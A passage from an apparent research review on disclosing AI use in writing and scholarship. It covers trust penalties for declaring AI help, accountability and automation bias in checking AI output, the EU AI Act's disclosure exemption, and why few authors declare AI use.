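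The researchers varied the content, told participants to judge it on coherence instead of artistry, and had them first read about AI's impressive abilities. None of this reliably reduced the penalty. Saying that a person had written the story with AI as a tool didn't help either, even when the text was an award-winning story by a human. The researchers' best explanation is that people find AI writing less authentic, which agrees with part of Schilke and Reimann's account.

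The individual experiments were less consistent than the average suggests. The *Online Appendix* describes one experiment with 2,755 people in which the AI label significantly lowered enjoyment but not ratings of quality or creativity. In another, 864 people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read a second piece, and the label had no significant effect on whether they did. A small effect would produce this pattern. These experiments also compared an AI label with a human label and had no unlabelled group, so part of the 6.2% could come from the human label raising ratings.

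A good reputation doesn't seem to protect authors. FIU News' *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator's reputation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Joel Carnevale and colleagues at Syracuse University asked people to evaluate a video game soundtrack. Some participants believed the composer was Hans Zimmer, who has won Academy Awards for film music, and others believed it was a novice. Carnevale explains in FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* that both lost reputation when participants learned of AI use. Zimmer's fame gave him a limited advantage, and only in how much of the work people credited to the composer. This suggests that an eminent scientist would also lose reputation, although a famous name may still raise a paper's ratings by more than a declaration lowers them.

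Carnevale adds that declaring no AI use brought no benefit over saying nothing. Honesty about AI use can therefore harm the reputations of people who use it without improving those of people who don't.

People may penalise an author for using AI even when they think no less of the work. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* reports three experiments and a field survey comparing creators who worked with AI to those who worked with another person. Ratings of the work did not reliably differ, but people thought less of the creators who used AI and believed they had put in less effort. A journal that looked only at review scores could miss this penalty, which might show up later when the author applies for a job.

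### Lecturers and peer reviewers

Most of these participants were not professional evaluators, though Schilke and Reimann's included legal analysts and hiring managers, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. Lecturers, who judge writing as part of their job, may also penalise people for disclosing AI use. The University of Economics – Varna summarises research by Vetter and colleagues (2025) in which students who disclosed AI use were more likely to be accused by lecturers than those who hid it. The students were not randomly assigned to disclose, so those who did may also have used AI more, or in ways their lecturers did not allow. Disclosure also gives lecturers evidence of AI use that is otherwise hard to get.

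Peer reviewers often suspect AI use even when none has been declared. In *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed 17 reviewers from leading human-computer interaction conferences three versions of each of two abstracts: the human original, a paraphrase by Google's Gemini and a version Gemini generated from the paper. The reviewers knew that AI might be involved but not where. They rated the abstracts on a scale from 0 (entirely human) to 10 (entirely AI), giving the originals 4.4, the generated versions 5.1 and the paraphrases 2.7.

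The reviewers thus suspected human authors more than authors who had paraphrased with AI. They rated all three versions about equally for accuracy, reliability, honesty, clarity and persuasiveness. But with 17 reviewers, the researchers could reliably detect only large differences, and every reviewer they recruited had already encountered or suspected undisclosed AI use. Hadan and colleagues want their findings to encourage authors to disclose, but the reviewers rated unlabelled text, so their ratings can't show how reviewers respond when authors disclose.

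Actual reviews offer some indirect evidence. Leysen and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) in which human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers in which a detector had found AI text, but not to strong papers with such text. The weak papers with AI text may have had other faults, and the reviewers may not have noticed the AI text.

Nobody appears to have tested how a declaration alone affects human peer reviewers of real submissions. A conference could do so without deceiving anybody by collecting true declarations from all authors, showing them to a random half of the reviewers, and comparing the two groups' scores for the same papers. If it also recorded which errors the reviewers found, it could tell whether a declaration makes them check more carefully or only give lower scores.

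The closest available evidence comes from Leysen and colleagues' experiment with AI reviewers, which found no significant penalty for declaring AI help with writing, code or research. But three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings when the declaration said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, even though it also said that the authors had reviewed each step. The largest drop was 0.48 points on a ten-point scale.

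A drop of that size can still get a paper rejected from a conference. The researchers simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, as ICLR did in 2026, and added a declaration of an AI agent to one accepted paper at a time. Those three models then rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of these papers than when they reviewed them again without the declaration. Declaring AI proofreading had little or no effect on the models' ratings. Schilke and Reimann's human participants did react to it, but they were rating how much they trusted someone, while the models were rating papers.

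### Prejudice or reasonable inference

The loss of trust after an author declares AI use may be a prejudice against honest authors. In every experiment that kept the text the same, people who rated it lower after a declaration had found nothing wrong with it. Zhu and colleagues' participants preferred whichever text was labelled as human-written, even when the labels were swapped. Schilke and Reimann found that people who use AI also condemn others for using it.

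But a declaration can also give readers accurate information that they can't get from the text. In Li and colleagues' study, writers who let ChatGPT write a first draft spent significantly less time on the task. A referee who can't rerun an experiment may reasonably have less confidence in it after learning that the authors delegated most of the work.

This defence works better for some judgements than for others. A reader can see all of a 250-word story, so the writer's effort has no bearing on how good it is, and a lower quality rating looks like prejudice. Li and colleagues also asked raters whether the writer deserved a bonus, and it may be fair to consider effort in that decision. Peer reviewers, however, can't see much of the work behind a paper. Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers who have doubts should examine the evidence, code and data, and that lowering a score just because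 the author declared AI use is a bias. That is right when reviewers can check those things, but some loss of confidence seems reasonable when they can't.

Three of Schilke and Reimann's results are hard to explain as inferences about effort or reliability alone, and are better explained as a penalty for breaking a norm. Students had less trust in a lecturer who used AI than in one who used a teaching assistant, although both had delegated the work. The students may have thought that AI was less accurate at grading, but in another comparison people had even less trust in a person who used AI than in AI doing the same task alone, although a person who checks the AI's work should usually make it more reliable. Declaring AI use also lowered trust when people already knew about the AI, so they can't have learned much from the declaration.

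Auditing papers can help show whether readers' lower trust in authors who declare AI use is prejudice or a reasonable inference. Suppose readers expect 90% of authors who declare no AI use to have checked their references, but only 75% of those who declare AI use. If an audit found that 75% of the authors who declared AI use had checked, readers would be right on average, though still unfair to the careful majority. If it found that 90% had checked, the entire 15-point difference in trust would be mistaken.

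Researchers could also vary AI use and evidence of checking independently. They would tell some readers that AI drafted a report and others that a human assistant did, and show half of each group a log of the author checking every figure. The penalty should disappear among readers who see the log if it comes from an inference that the author took less care, but remain if it comes from prejudice. Schilke and Reimann's statement that a human had reviewed the AI's output is a weak version of this test, because anyone can make that claim, so readers have reason to doubt it.

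The trust penalty for declaring AI use may also lead authors to do less of the work themselves. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, people made images with an AI tool, and most of those who expected a disclosure left the work to AI because they feared that audiences would not recognise their contribution. If authors who write papers respond in the same way, readers who assume that a declaration means little human effort will be right more often, partly because of their own assumption.

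### Whether the penalty is fading

Schilke and Reimann expect that the penalty may fade. If people doubt an author's commitment because AI use seems unusual, they should have less reason to doubt it once most authors use AI. In some fields, most authors may already do so. Leysen and colleagues read the AI statements of 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, and none of the authors reported working without AI. Familiarity could also explain why the Microsoft engineers were indifferent to an AI label.

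Evidence is mixed on whether people who are more familiar with AI penalise its disclosure less. Nakano and colleagues found a smaller penalty among readers who knew more about AI. In Li and colleagues' study, the penalty for AI drafts came mainly from raters unfamiliar with ChatGPT, but the penalty for edited stories came mainly from those who knew it well. Schilke and Reimann found that a favourable attitude to technology reduced the penalty without removing it, and that frequent users of AI still trusted people less for disclosing its use. Frequent use may not prevent this loss of trust if people still see AI as a shortcut.

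Raj and his colleagues found a penalty throughout their two years of data collection, but they changed the texts, questions and AI models between experiments, so their results can't show whether the penalty gradually declined. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment every year with similar participants. Peer reviewers would be a good group to start with, because their own use of AI is changing quickly. In the meantime, journals with a policy like JACC's don't ask about AI used only for writing. This spares honest authors the penalty, though they could still lose trust if someone else reveals that they used AI.

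## Who is held accountable when AI wrote the text

Readers may trust an author less for declaring AI use, but the declaration doesn't settle who has to answer for the text. Suppose a health magazine prints an AI-drafted article that gives ten times the right dose of a painkiller. If the editor knew that AI had written the draft, the editor may have felt more responsible for checking it, and may also have demanded more of the journalist who submitted it. If a reader falls ill, someone has to take the blame, whether the journalist, the editor, the magazine or the company that made the model. An AI label could change how responsible the editor feels, what the editor demands of the journalist, or who is blamed, without changing the other two.

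### When accountability improves judgement

Psychologists usually study accountability by telling some participants that they will have to explain their decisions. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes experiments from the 1980s in which Philip Tetlock found that accountable people gave less weight to whatever they had learned first. That would help a referee who reads a polished introduction before an empty proof. Accountable people were also less inclined to attribute someone's behaviour to character when circumstances were the cause.

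In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. According to Wilkins, they found that it usually helped most when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they did not know.

Both conditions make sense, because people who learn only afterwards that they must explain a decision already have something to defend, and people who know their audience's opinion can simply agree with it. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to. Similarly, an editor whose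 boss dislikes AI prose might rewrite dozens of sentences to please them and still miss a wrong dose in the text.

The experiments most relevant to checking AI text used flight simulators. In one, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map through 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

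Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They underrated the aid, estimating that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. Doubting the aid was evidently not enough to make them check it. The aid still helped overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it.

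In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces such errors. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, and Wilkins reports that errors of both omission and commission fell. A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors when the aid was 60% reliable than when it was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

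Accountability may affect professionals less. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with trained pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots already answer to employers and regulators, so a researcher's request for an explanation may add little. The same could be true of experienced editors.

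Asking people how accountable they feel may not reveal much either. In Wilkins' own experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This is another reason for caution about the six interviews from the abstract trial. However, people who believe nobody is recording their game may try less hard, so the experiment doesn't clearly show the effect of expecting an interview.

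### What a source label leaves out

A label reading "written by AI" meets few of the conditions for useful accountability. Editors usually see it before they start work, which is the right time, but it gives them no reason to expect questions about their editing and doesn't identify an audience whose views they would have to anticipate.

Reminding people of their responsibility may not make them check AI output more carefully. *Check the box!* reports an experiment in which people selected job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who read about the system's errors checked its information more thoroughly, but those who read about their own responsibility did not. If editors respond similarly, a label that warns of invented references would prompt more checking than one that reminds them they are responsible for the text. However, the experiment tested only a reminder of responsibility,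 which is much weaker than telling people to expect an interview.

A label could still affect accountability by removing a person the editor might otherwise rely on. *Check the box!* describes diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave some of it to their co-workers. An editor who sees a cardiologist's name on a paragraph may assume that the cardiologist checked the dose. If the label names only AI, the editor can't assume that. This would explain why far fewer code reviewers say they trust the reasoning behind AI changes than say they trust the reasoning behind a colleague's.

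However, *Check the box!* points out that people also hand over responsibility to machines. An editor who thinks the model is good with numbers may leave the dose to it. The label should therefore make editors feel more responsible only if they think AI is less dependable than the human author it replaced.

Researchers could test this by giving editors a text with planted errors, with or without an AI label. The researchers would tell half the editors in each group to expect questions about their edits from an expert whose opinion of AI the editors don't know. If the label works by making editors feel answerable, it should help less when they already expect questions. If it works because editors use it to work out which errors to look for, it should help about equally whether or not they expect questions.

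### What reviewers want from the person who submits the work

Reviewers may also demand more of an author who uses AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which gives the most detailed evidence, asked 239 code reviewers what they require before they start a detailed review of a change written mainly by AI. The reviewers appear to be the same ones as in Rahman and colleagues' survey of checking methods.

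| Requirement before reviewing an AI-written change | Reviewers who apply it |
|---|---|
| The change passes automated tests | 66.5% |
| The description makes its purpose clear | 56.9% |
| Evidence that a known human will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| An explicit statement of who owns the code | 32.2% |
| The same requirements whoever wrote it | 19.2% |

Besides a declaration of AI use, many of these reviewers want to know who will repair the code if it breaks next month. One respondent wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". The researchers conclude that disclosure alone is too weak. They recommend a record of what AI generated, what a human revised, which checks were run, which assumptions remain untested and who will maintain the result.

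Many software projects have similar priorities. The survey cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and only 51% required disclosure.

The demand for an owner comes partly from a dispute over whose time is spent. Since AI-written changes became common, 77.8% of respondents have had more changes to review. One complained that AI could save an author ten minutes and take up an hour of the reviewer's time. In that case the team loses 50 minutes on each change, but the author still gains ten and has no reason to stop. If the author spent 20 minutes testing and explaining the code, and this cut the extra review to 15 minutes, the team would lose only 25. But the author would be ten minutes worse off than without AI, so reviewers can't rely on goodwill alone.

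Reviewers do not seem to want to punish people for using AI. When they suspect that a newcomer has submitted AI code without much thought, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understand it before review, and only 12.6% would close a change that looked like unedited AI output. Reviewers judge newcomers mainly by their behavior during the review. A professional response to feedback was highly influential for 82.4% of reviewers, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. Behavior during review is a fairer test than prose style because an author who used AI carefully can pass it.

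These are reviewers' own accounts, and some questions mentioned low-effort AI contributions or stricter criteria, which may have encouraged complaints. The answers don't show that naming an owner improves the review. Some respondents said they treated AI code much like any other code when a trusted person vouched for it. That may be sensible, but it could also restore the deference that an AI label removes.

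### Naming the person who checked the text

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a label that disclosed AI's role and came with the name of the person who had checked the text. In a first-year economics course at a British university, a lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which generates material from uploaded documents, to make podcasts, question-and-answer lists and study guides. The students' teaching assistant checked everything against the course documents and corrected or regenerated anything vague or wrong. Students then received the material under the label "AI-generated and academically verified", with the teaching assistant's name on the verification note.

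Only the second half of the course had these materials, and only in 2024/25. Dang and Nguyen compared how marks changed in each half from the previous year, when neither half had them. Each year had 85 students.

| | Mean mark out of 50, 2023/24 | Mean mark out of 50, 2024/25 | Marks below 60%, 2023/24 | Marks below 60%, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, no AI materials | 35.87 | 34.26 | 6 | 16 |
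| Second half, AI materials in 2024/25 | 34.12 | 34.85 | 20 | 9 |

The second half gained 2.34 marks relative to the first (p = .045), and about three-quarters of that gain was among the weakest fifth of students. Dang and Nguyen argue that weaker students benefit most because they are least able to check AI material themselves, so an expert who checks it beforehand saves them more work.

The marks only weakly support that argument. Of the 2.34 marks, 1.61 come from a fall in the first half of the course and only 0.73 from a rise in the second. One exam covered both halves, so students may have spent more time revising the half with new materials and neglected the other. Dang and Nguyen point out that students' marks in the two halves became more closely correlated, the opposite of what they would expect from such a shift, but the change could easily be due to chance (p = .135). No students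 received the same materials unchecked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of verification from that of extra podcasts and quizzes.

Interviews and feedback from 36 students are more informative about the label. Several trusted the materials because they knew the person who had checked them. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA [graduate teaching assistant]." Another said that the verification led to deeper questions about the content, while a third stopped listening for mistakes and relaxed. Dang and Nguyen stress that students kept thinking critically, but the third student's reaction is also what a working verification label should produce, since readers can reasonably check less when someone competent has checked for them.

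The label could stay in place after the checking has become careless. Producing and checking each week's materials took about 30 minutes, most of it spent on checking. Listening to the ten-minute podcast once would take a third of that time. If the lecturer doubled the amount of material without giving the assistant more time, students would see the same reassuring name on less carefully checked work. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when. Planting a few errors in the drafts would also show whether the checker still finds them.

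### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that declaring AI use shouldn't spread the blame for an error, even if it shows that a machine wrote the faulty sentence. People who put little effort or skill into a good AI text deserve less credit for it, but they can still deserve full blame for a harmful one, since they chose to use the tool and publish the result.

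In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text using a standard language model, a model trained on their own earlier writing, or no AI. Participants generally gave more credit for a beneficial text if the person had used the personal model rather than the standard one. For harmful texts, the type of model made no significant difference to the blame, except to some extent in China. British participants blamed people who had used either model more than those who had written unaided.

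The declaration would therefore be a poor excuse for the journalist in the painkiller example. Readers might give the journalist less credit for a well-written article but at least as much blame for the wrong dose. This matches the formal rules in medicine, where the ICMJE does not allow AI tools to be authors. But the participants judged a single user, while a published article also has an editor and a publisher. An editor who knew that AI had written the draft might get more blame for missing the error, because the label was a warning, or less, because the journalist should have checked first. Researchers could test this by keeping the error the same and varying whether the journalist or the editor knew about the AI.

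### The European Union's rule

European Union law links disclosure to responsibility. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, organisations and professionals must disclose their use of AI to generate or manipulate text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, this duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission says the rule took effect on August 2, 2026.

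"Public interest" has a broad meaning here. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists politics, justice, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments open to public debate, so an article about painkillers would almost certainly qualify. In an example from DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, an investment website that publishes AI-generated market commentary without substantive human editorial review would have to disclose the AI's role.

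The Commission's final guidelines, dated July 20, 2026, interpret the exemption strictly. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* summarises the requirements:

- a human must examine the substance of the text and check its facts
- superficial, formal or automated checks do not count
- the public must be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility
- a substantive change by AI after the editor's approval ends the exemption

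The European Commission prepared its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) alongside a code of practice on marking and labelling AI content. Following a code of practice is one way for organisations to show that they comply with Article 50(4), according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The exemption resembles the view of Krumholz at JACC, who holds authors responsible for their prose without asking whether AI wrote it. But editors need to know about AI use even when readers don't. An editor who doesn't know that a draft came from AI can't tell whether the magazine needs the exemption, and if a colleague asks a chatbot to rewrite the article after approval, the magazine could lose the exemption without anyone noticing.

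Evidence on how people check AI output gives some reason to doubt the law's assumption that human review is a good enough substitute for telling readers that AI wrote the text. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who checked AI suggestions made fewer corrections when they also had to type the right value for each error they flagged. Editors face this extra work constantly, since an editor who doubts a dose has to find the correct one. Paying participants a bonus didn't help, but those who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research in which people who had come to rely on direct answers from AI later missed even obvious mistakes.

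Suppose a publisher reviews 100 AI-drafted articles, ten of which contain a serious error. If its editors repair 58% of the errors, as the informed participants in Tang and colleagues' code experiment did, about four faulty articles will reach the public without an AI label. The real number could be much higher or lower, because checking an article is a different task from repairing code.

Even so, the exemption may benefit readers. AI labels did not help Altay and Gilardi's participants tell true headlines from false ones, so a label probably wouldn't help readers much to find those four articles. A review that removes six errors out of ten is more useful, if it happens. Publishers have an incentive to claim that it did, because a label can make an article seem less accurate. An unchanged draft doesn't show whether an editor checked it thoroughly or never opened it, so regulators would need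 records, such as a list of the sources the editor consulted.

A publisher that relies on the exemption also knows before publication that it may have to justify its checks. This comes closer than a bare label to the conditions Lerner and Tetlock identified. But a company can hold editorial responsibility, so the employee who checks the facts may not feel that pressure. In Dang and Nguyen's study, students trusted the material because they knew the checker personally. A company's name in small print at the foot of a website is unlikely to have the same effect on readers or on the employee.

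### A paper signed by an AI model

An AI company could also post a mathematics paper with its own model as the only author. Suppose the model found the proof, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The model's signature shows where the argument came from about as clearly as a declaration can, but it doesn't identify a person who answers for the paper. The model may be able to explain a step or propose a correction, which is part of being accountable. But it has no job or professional standing to lose if the paper is wrong, and the company can replace it with a new version. In practice, only the researchers who confirmed the proof and the company that published it can answer for the paper.

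This matters less for the proof than for most texts, because mathematicians can check the formal version themselves with proof-checking software, without trusting the model or the company. They would still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem and that the paper's explanation matches the formal proof. If either were wrong, readers would need someone to correct the record.

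A clinical trial report signed by a model would be much harder to accept, because no proof checker can establish that patients took the right dose or that a hospital recorded every side effect. A journal that follows the ICMJE's rules would have to refuse the model as an author and ask for humans who take responsibility for the report. To tell reviewers who could answer their questions about the data, the journal would also need to find out which of those humans had checked the patient records.

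## What a declaration means when most authors stay silent

To find out who checked an AI-assisted paper, a journal first has to know that AI was used. It relies almost entirely on authors to disclose this, and few report any AI use.

### How often authors declare AI use

The best counts come from medical publishers that require every author to answer a question about AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, counts the answers at 13 journals of the American JAMA Network. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a MedPage Today report reposted by Awesome Capital, has later figures from the same team. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, gives a similar count for 49 journals of the British BMJ Group.

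Other researchers searched published papers for statements about AI use. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers one specialty, while *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, by He and Bu (2025) of Peking University, covers all fields.

| Papers | Period | Number | Where the declaration appeared | Share declaring AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
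| JAMA Network submissions | September 2023 to May 2025 | 82,829 | Answer to a compulsory question | 2.7% |
| JAMA Network submissions, longer period | August 2023 to October 2025 | Over 105,000 | Answer to a compulsory question | 3.3% |
| BMJ Group submissions | April to November 2024 | 25,114 | Answer to a compulsory question | 5.7% |
| Medical education articles | January to July 2025 | 2,046 | Statement in the article | 2.5% |
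| Published papers in all fields | From 2023 to 2025 | 75,172 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% (76 papers) |

Disclosure rates rose from 1.71% to 5.97% over the longer JAMA Network study, and from 4.5% to 7.3% at BMJ between April and October 2024. None of these counts extends into 2026, so current rates are probably higher.

He and Bu's figure is so low partly because they counted only statements about help with writing that appeared in the methods or acknowledgements. Some journals ask for declarations in a separate section before the references or through the submission system, where their search may have missed them.

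It is harder to say how many authors used AI without disclosing it. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. The published version, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), gives a range of 28% to 76%. But the survey figures are shares of researchers, while the disclosure rate is a share of manuscripts. A researcher who used a chatbot on one paper last year counts as a user in the survey, but may honestly answer "no" when submitting the next three papers.

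Honest answers probably don't explain the whole gap. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports a survey of 1,017 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature. A third said they had never disclosed their AI use, but in medicine 70% said they always did. If authors declared at least 70% of the AI use in medical manuscripts, the JAMA Network's latest declaration rate of 5.97% would mean that no more than 8.5% of its manuscripts involved AI (5.97 / 0.7), which is hard to believe for late 2025. Some respondents may have overstated how open they are, or not counted polishing as AI use.

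He and Bu estimated actual AI use from vocabulary. Suppose, for example, that human authors use the adjective "intricate" once per 1,000 abstracts and AI uses it nine times. If a large set of abstracts contains it 2.6 times per 1,000, about a fifth of the set looks like AI text, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. The researchers fitted this share to all the adjectives at once. For early 2025, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that declared it. Since 0.43% of papers declared AI use in that quarter, this implies that about 17% showed signs of it.

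A reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) objected that the suspected authors may not have used AI. The objection is fair for any one paper, and He and Bu agree that their method works only for groups of papers. It is less convincing as an explanation of the overall trend, because three other detection methods also showed AI text increasing.

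Vocabulary also can't reveal whether AI wrote code or cleaned data. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared declarations with the results of an AI-prose detector for economics working papers from 24 series. The detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that declared AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers declared it. About four in five classifiable declarations mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis. Declarations and detectors therefore seem to pick out largely different papers, and neither gives a reliable count of AI use.

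### Why authors say nothing

Authors have reason to fear declaring AI use, since it can lower trust in them. In a survey of more than 2,600 researchers that Oxford University Press published in September 2026, 44% worried that disclosing AI use would harm how others saw their work. The fear may be strongest for the papers where disclosure matters most. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that a declaration does an author little harm on a minor paper but feels risky on one that might establish their reputation, and authors can't tell in advance which papers those will be.

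Confusion seems even more common than fear, since 74% in the same survey were unsure what to disclose. One respondent's solution was to "make sure my AI use is undetectable". Only 36% kept records of their AI use, so many of the others would have to reconstruct months of work from memory to write an accurate statement.

The rules don't help much. Matsubara points out that many journals ask authors to declare AI use when it helps to "revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar. That distinction is hard to draw for the reasons Turner gave. Matsubara adds that authors may even be afraid to admit they didn't use AI if they report important results in awkward English that a chatbot could have fixed.

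Outright bans give people a stronger reason to stay silent. The JAMA Network also asks its peer reviewers about AI, and fewer than 1% at each of its journals reported using it. Perlis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the guidance forbids such use. A reviewer who answers "yes" may be admitting to breaking the rules.

Finally, journals can't reliably check the answers. "We simply have to trust authors to be honest," Perlis told MedPage Today. Perlis still considers the question valuable, because answering it makes authors think at least briefly about their responsibility for the whole article. Even if editors learn nothing from the answer, the question can have this benefit as long as authors think before they tick the box.

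### What silence tells a checker

The value of a declaration depends on how many AI users make one. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 authors use AI and only 3% of those declare it. An editor sees 18 declarations and 982 silent authors, of whom 582 used AI. The probability that a silent author used AI is therefore 582 / 982, or about 59%, compared with the 60% the editor would have estimated before seeing any declarations.

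If 80% of the users declared it instead, the editor would see 480 declarations and 520 silent authors, of whom 120 used AI. The probability for a silent author would fall to about 23%. In general, if a share *u* of authors use AI, a share *d* of those declare it and nobody declares it falsely, the probability is

*u*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ud*).

The next table adds the error rates from the earlier made-up example, in which 10% of AI texts and 2% of human texts contained an error.

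| AI users who declare it | Silent authors who used AI | Silent authors' texts with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 6.8% |
| 3% | 59% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 23% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 7% | 2.6% |

In that example, checking a text was worthwhile when the chance of an error was above about 4.2%. When 3% of AI users declare their use, the editor should check every text, just as if there were no declarations. The editor can safely skip the undeclared texts only when about three-quarters of users declare, because the chance of an error in those texts then falls below that threshold.

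An editor without time to check everything could still start with the declared texts, but at a 3% declaration rate there would be only 18. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) similarly objects to relying on disclosure because, if nobody can verify declarations at scale, reviewers still have to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated.

The calculation also assumes that authors who hide AI use are as careful as those who declare it. If the 120 hidden users in the second case had errors in 20% of their texts, the error rate among silent authors would be 6.2% instead of 3.8%, and the editor would again have to check all of them despite the high rate of declaration.

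### Honest authors pay and hidden users don't

Economists call this kind of problem adverse selection. In George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same lack of information in academic life. If editors and hiring committees can't tell AI-assisted work from other work, they may choose people who are skilled at using AI over people who are skilled at research.

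Declaring AI use can put honest authors at a disadvantage. Suppose two researchers use the same chatbot in the same way and compete for one place in a journal. The one who declares it may lose some of the reviewers' trust, while the one who hides it loses nothing unless someone finds out. Reviewers and readers get most of the benefit of the declaration, but the author takes the risk. After losing a few such contests, an honest author may stop declaring too. Such authors would still submit papers, unlike the sellers of good cars who leave Akerlof's market, but readers would no longer learn that AI was used.

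The JAMA Network's figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Awesome Capital reports that declarations were more common on manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review than on those accepted or sent back for revision. Editors may have held the declarations against those manuscripts. But declarations were also more common on opinion pieces and among authors from countries where English isn't an official language, and those manuscripts may have fared differently for other reasons.

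Castellacci and colleagues argue that hidden AI help matters even when it makes a paper better, because universities also use papers to predict what a researcher will do next, and hidden help makes that prediction less reliable. This argument is stronger for a hiring committee than for a journal editor, who mainly needs to know whether the paper is right.

In theory, silence could become informative without any rule. If sellers could prove the quality of their goods for free, those with the best goods would do so, then those with the next best, until buyers assumed the worst of anyone who said nothing. Real markets often don't work this way. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites research on nutrition labels, where makers of healthier foods volunteer the information, makers of unhealthy ones often don't, and mandatory labels help. Authors who avoid AI are in a weaker position than makers of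 healthy food because they can't easily prove they avoided it, and in Carnevale's research, declaring no AI use brought no benefit over saying nothing.

### How declaring AI use could become normal

Castellacci and colleagues conclude that disclosure must be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. ICLR, the machine learning conference, provides the clearest sign that a mandatory section can get authors to disclose. In 2026 it required authors to disclose any use of language models, and 64% of submissions did. For 2027, every paper must contain a section on AI use, and no authors denied using AI in the 160 papers that Leysen and colleagues sampled.

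The new section may be only part of the explanation, since AI use probably also grew that year and machine learning researchers have less reason than most to be embarrassed by it. Authors can also be vague about how much AI did. Leysen and colleagues found statements such as "Assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting commas or writing the argument. They classified 61 of the 159 papers that reported AI help as having help with the text only, but they placed unclear statements at the lowest level that fitted. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* describes how authors may play down AI's role without quite lying. If they developed an idea in conversation with a chatbot and then rewrote the paper by hand, they may think of the AI as scaffolding they have since taken down.

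In economics, declarations have spread without one common rule. According to Fourie, the share of working papers declaring AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five between July and October 2026. Economists already thank their research assistants in print, and most declarations describe similar work, so crediting an AI tool may feel like an extension of that habit. Fourie reports using one model to draft the text of his or her own paper, another to coordinate the revision and edit it, and a third to help with the code. Still, one in five is well below any plausible rate of AI use.

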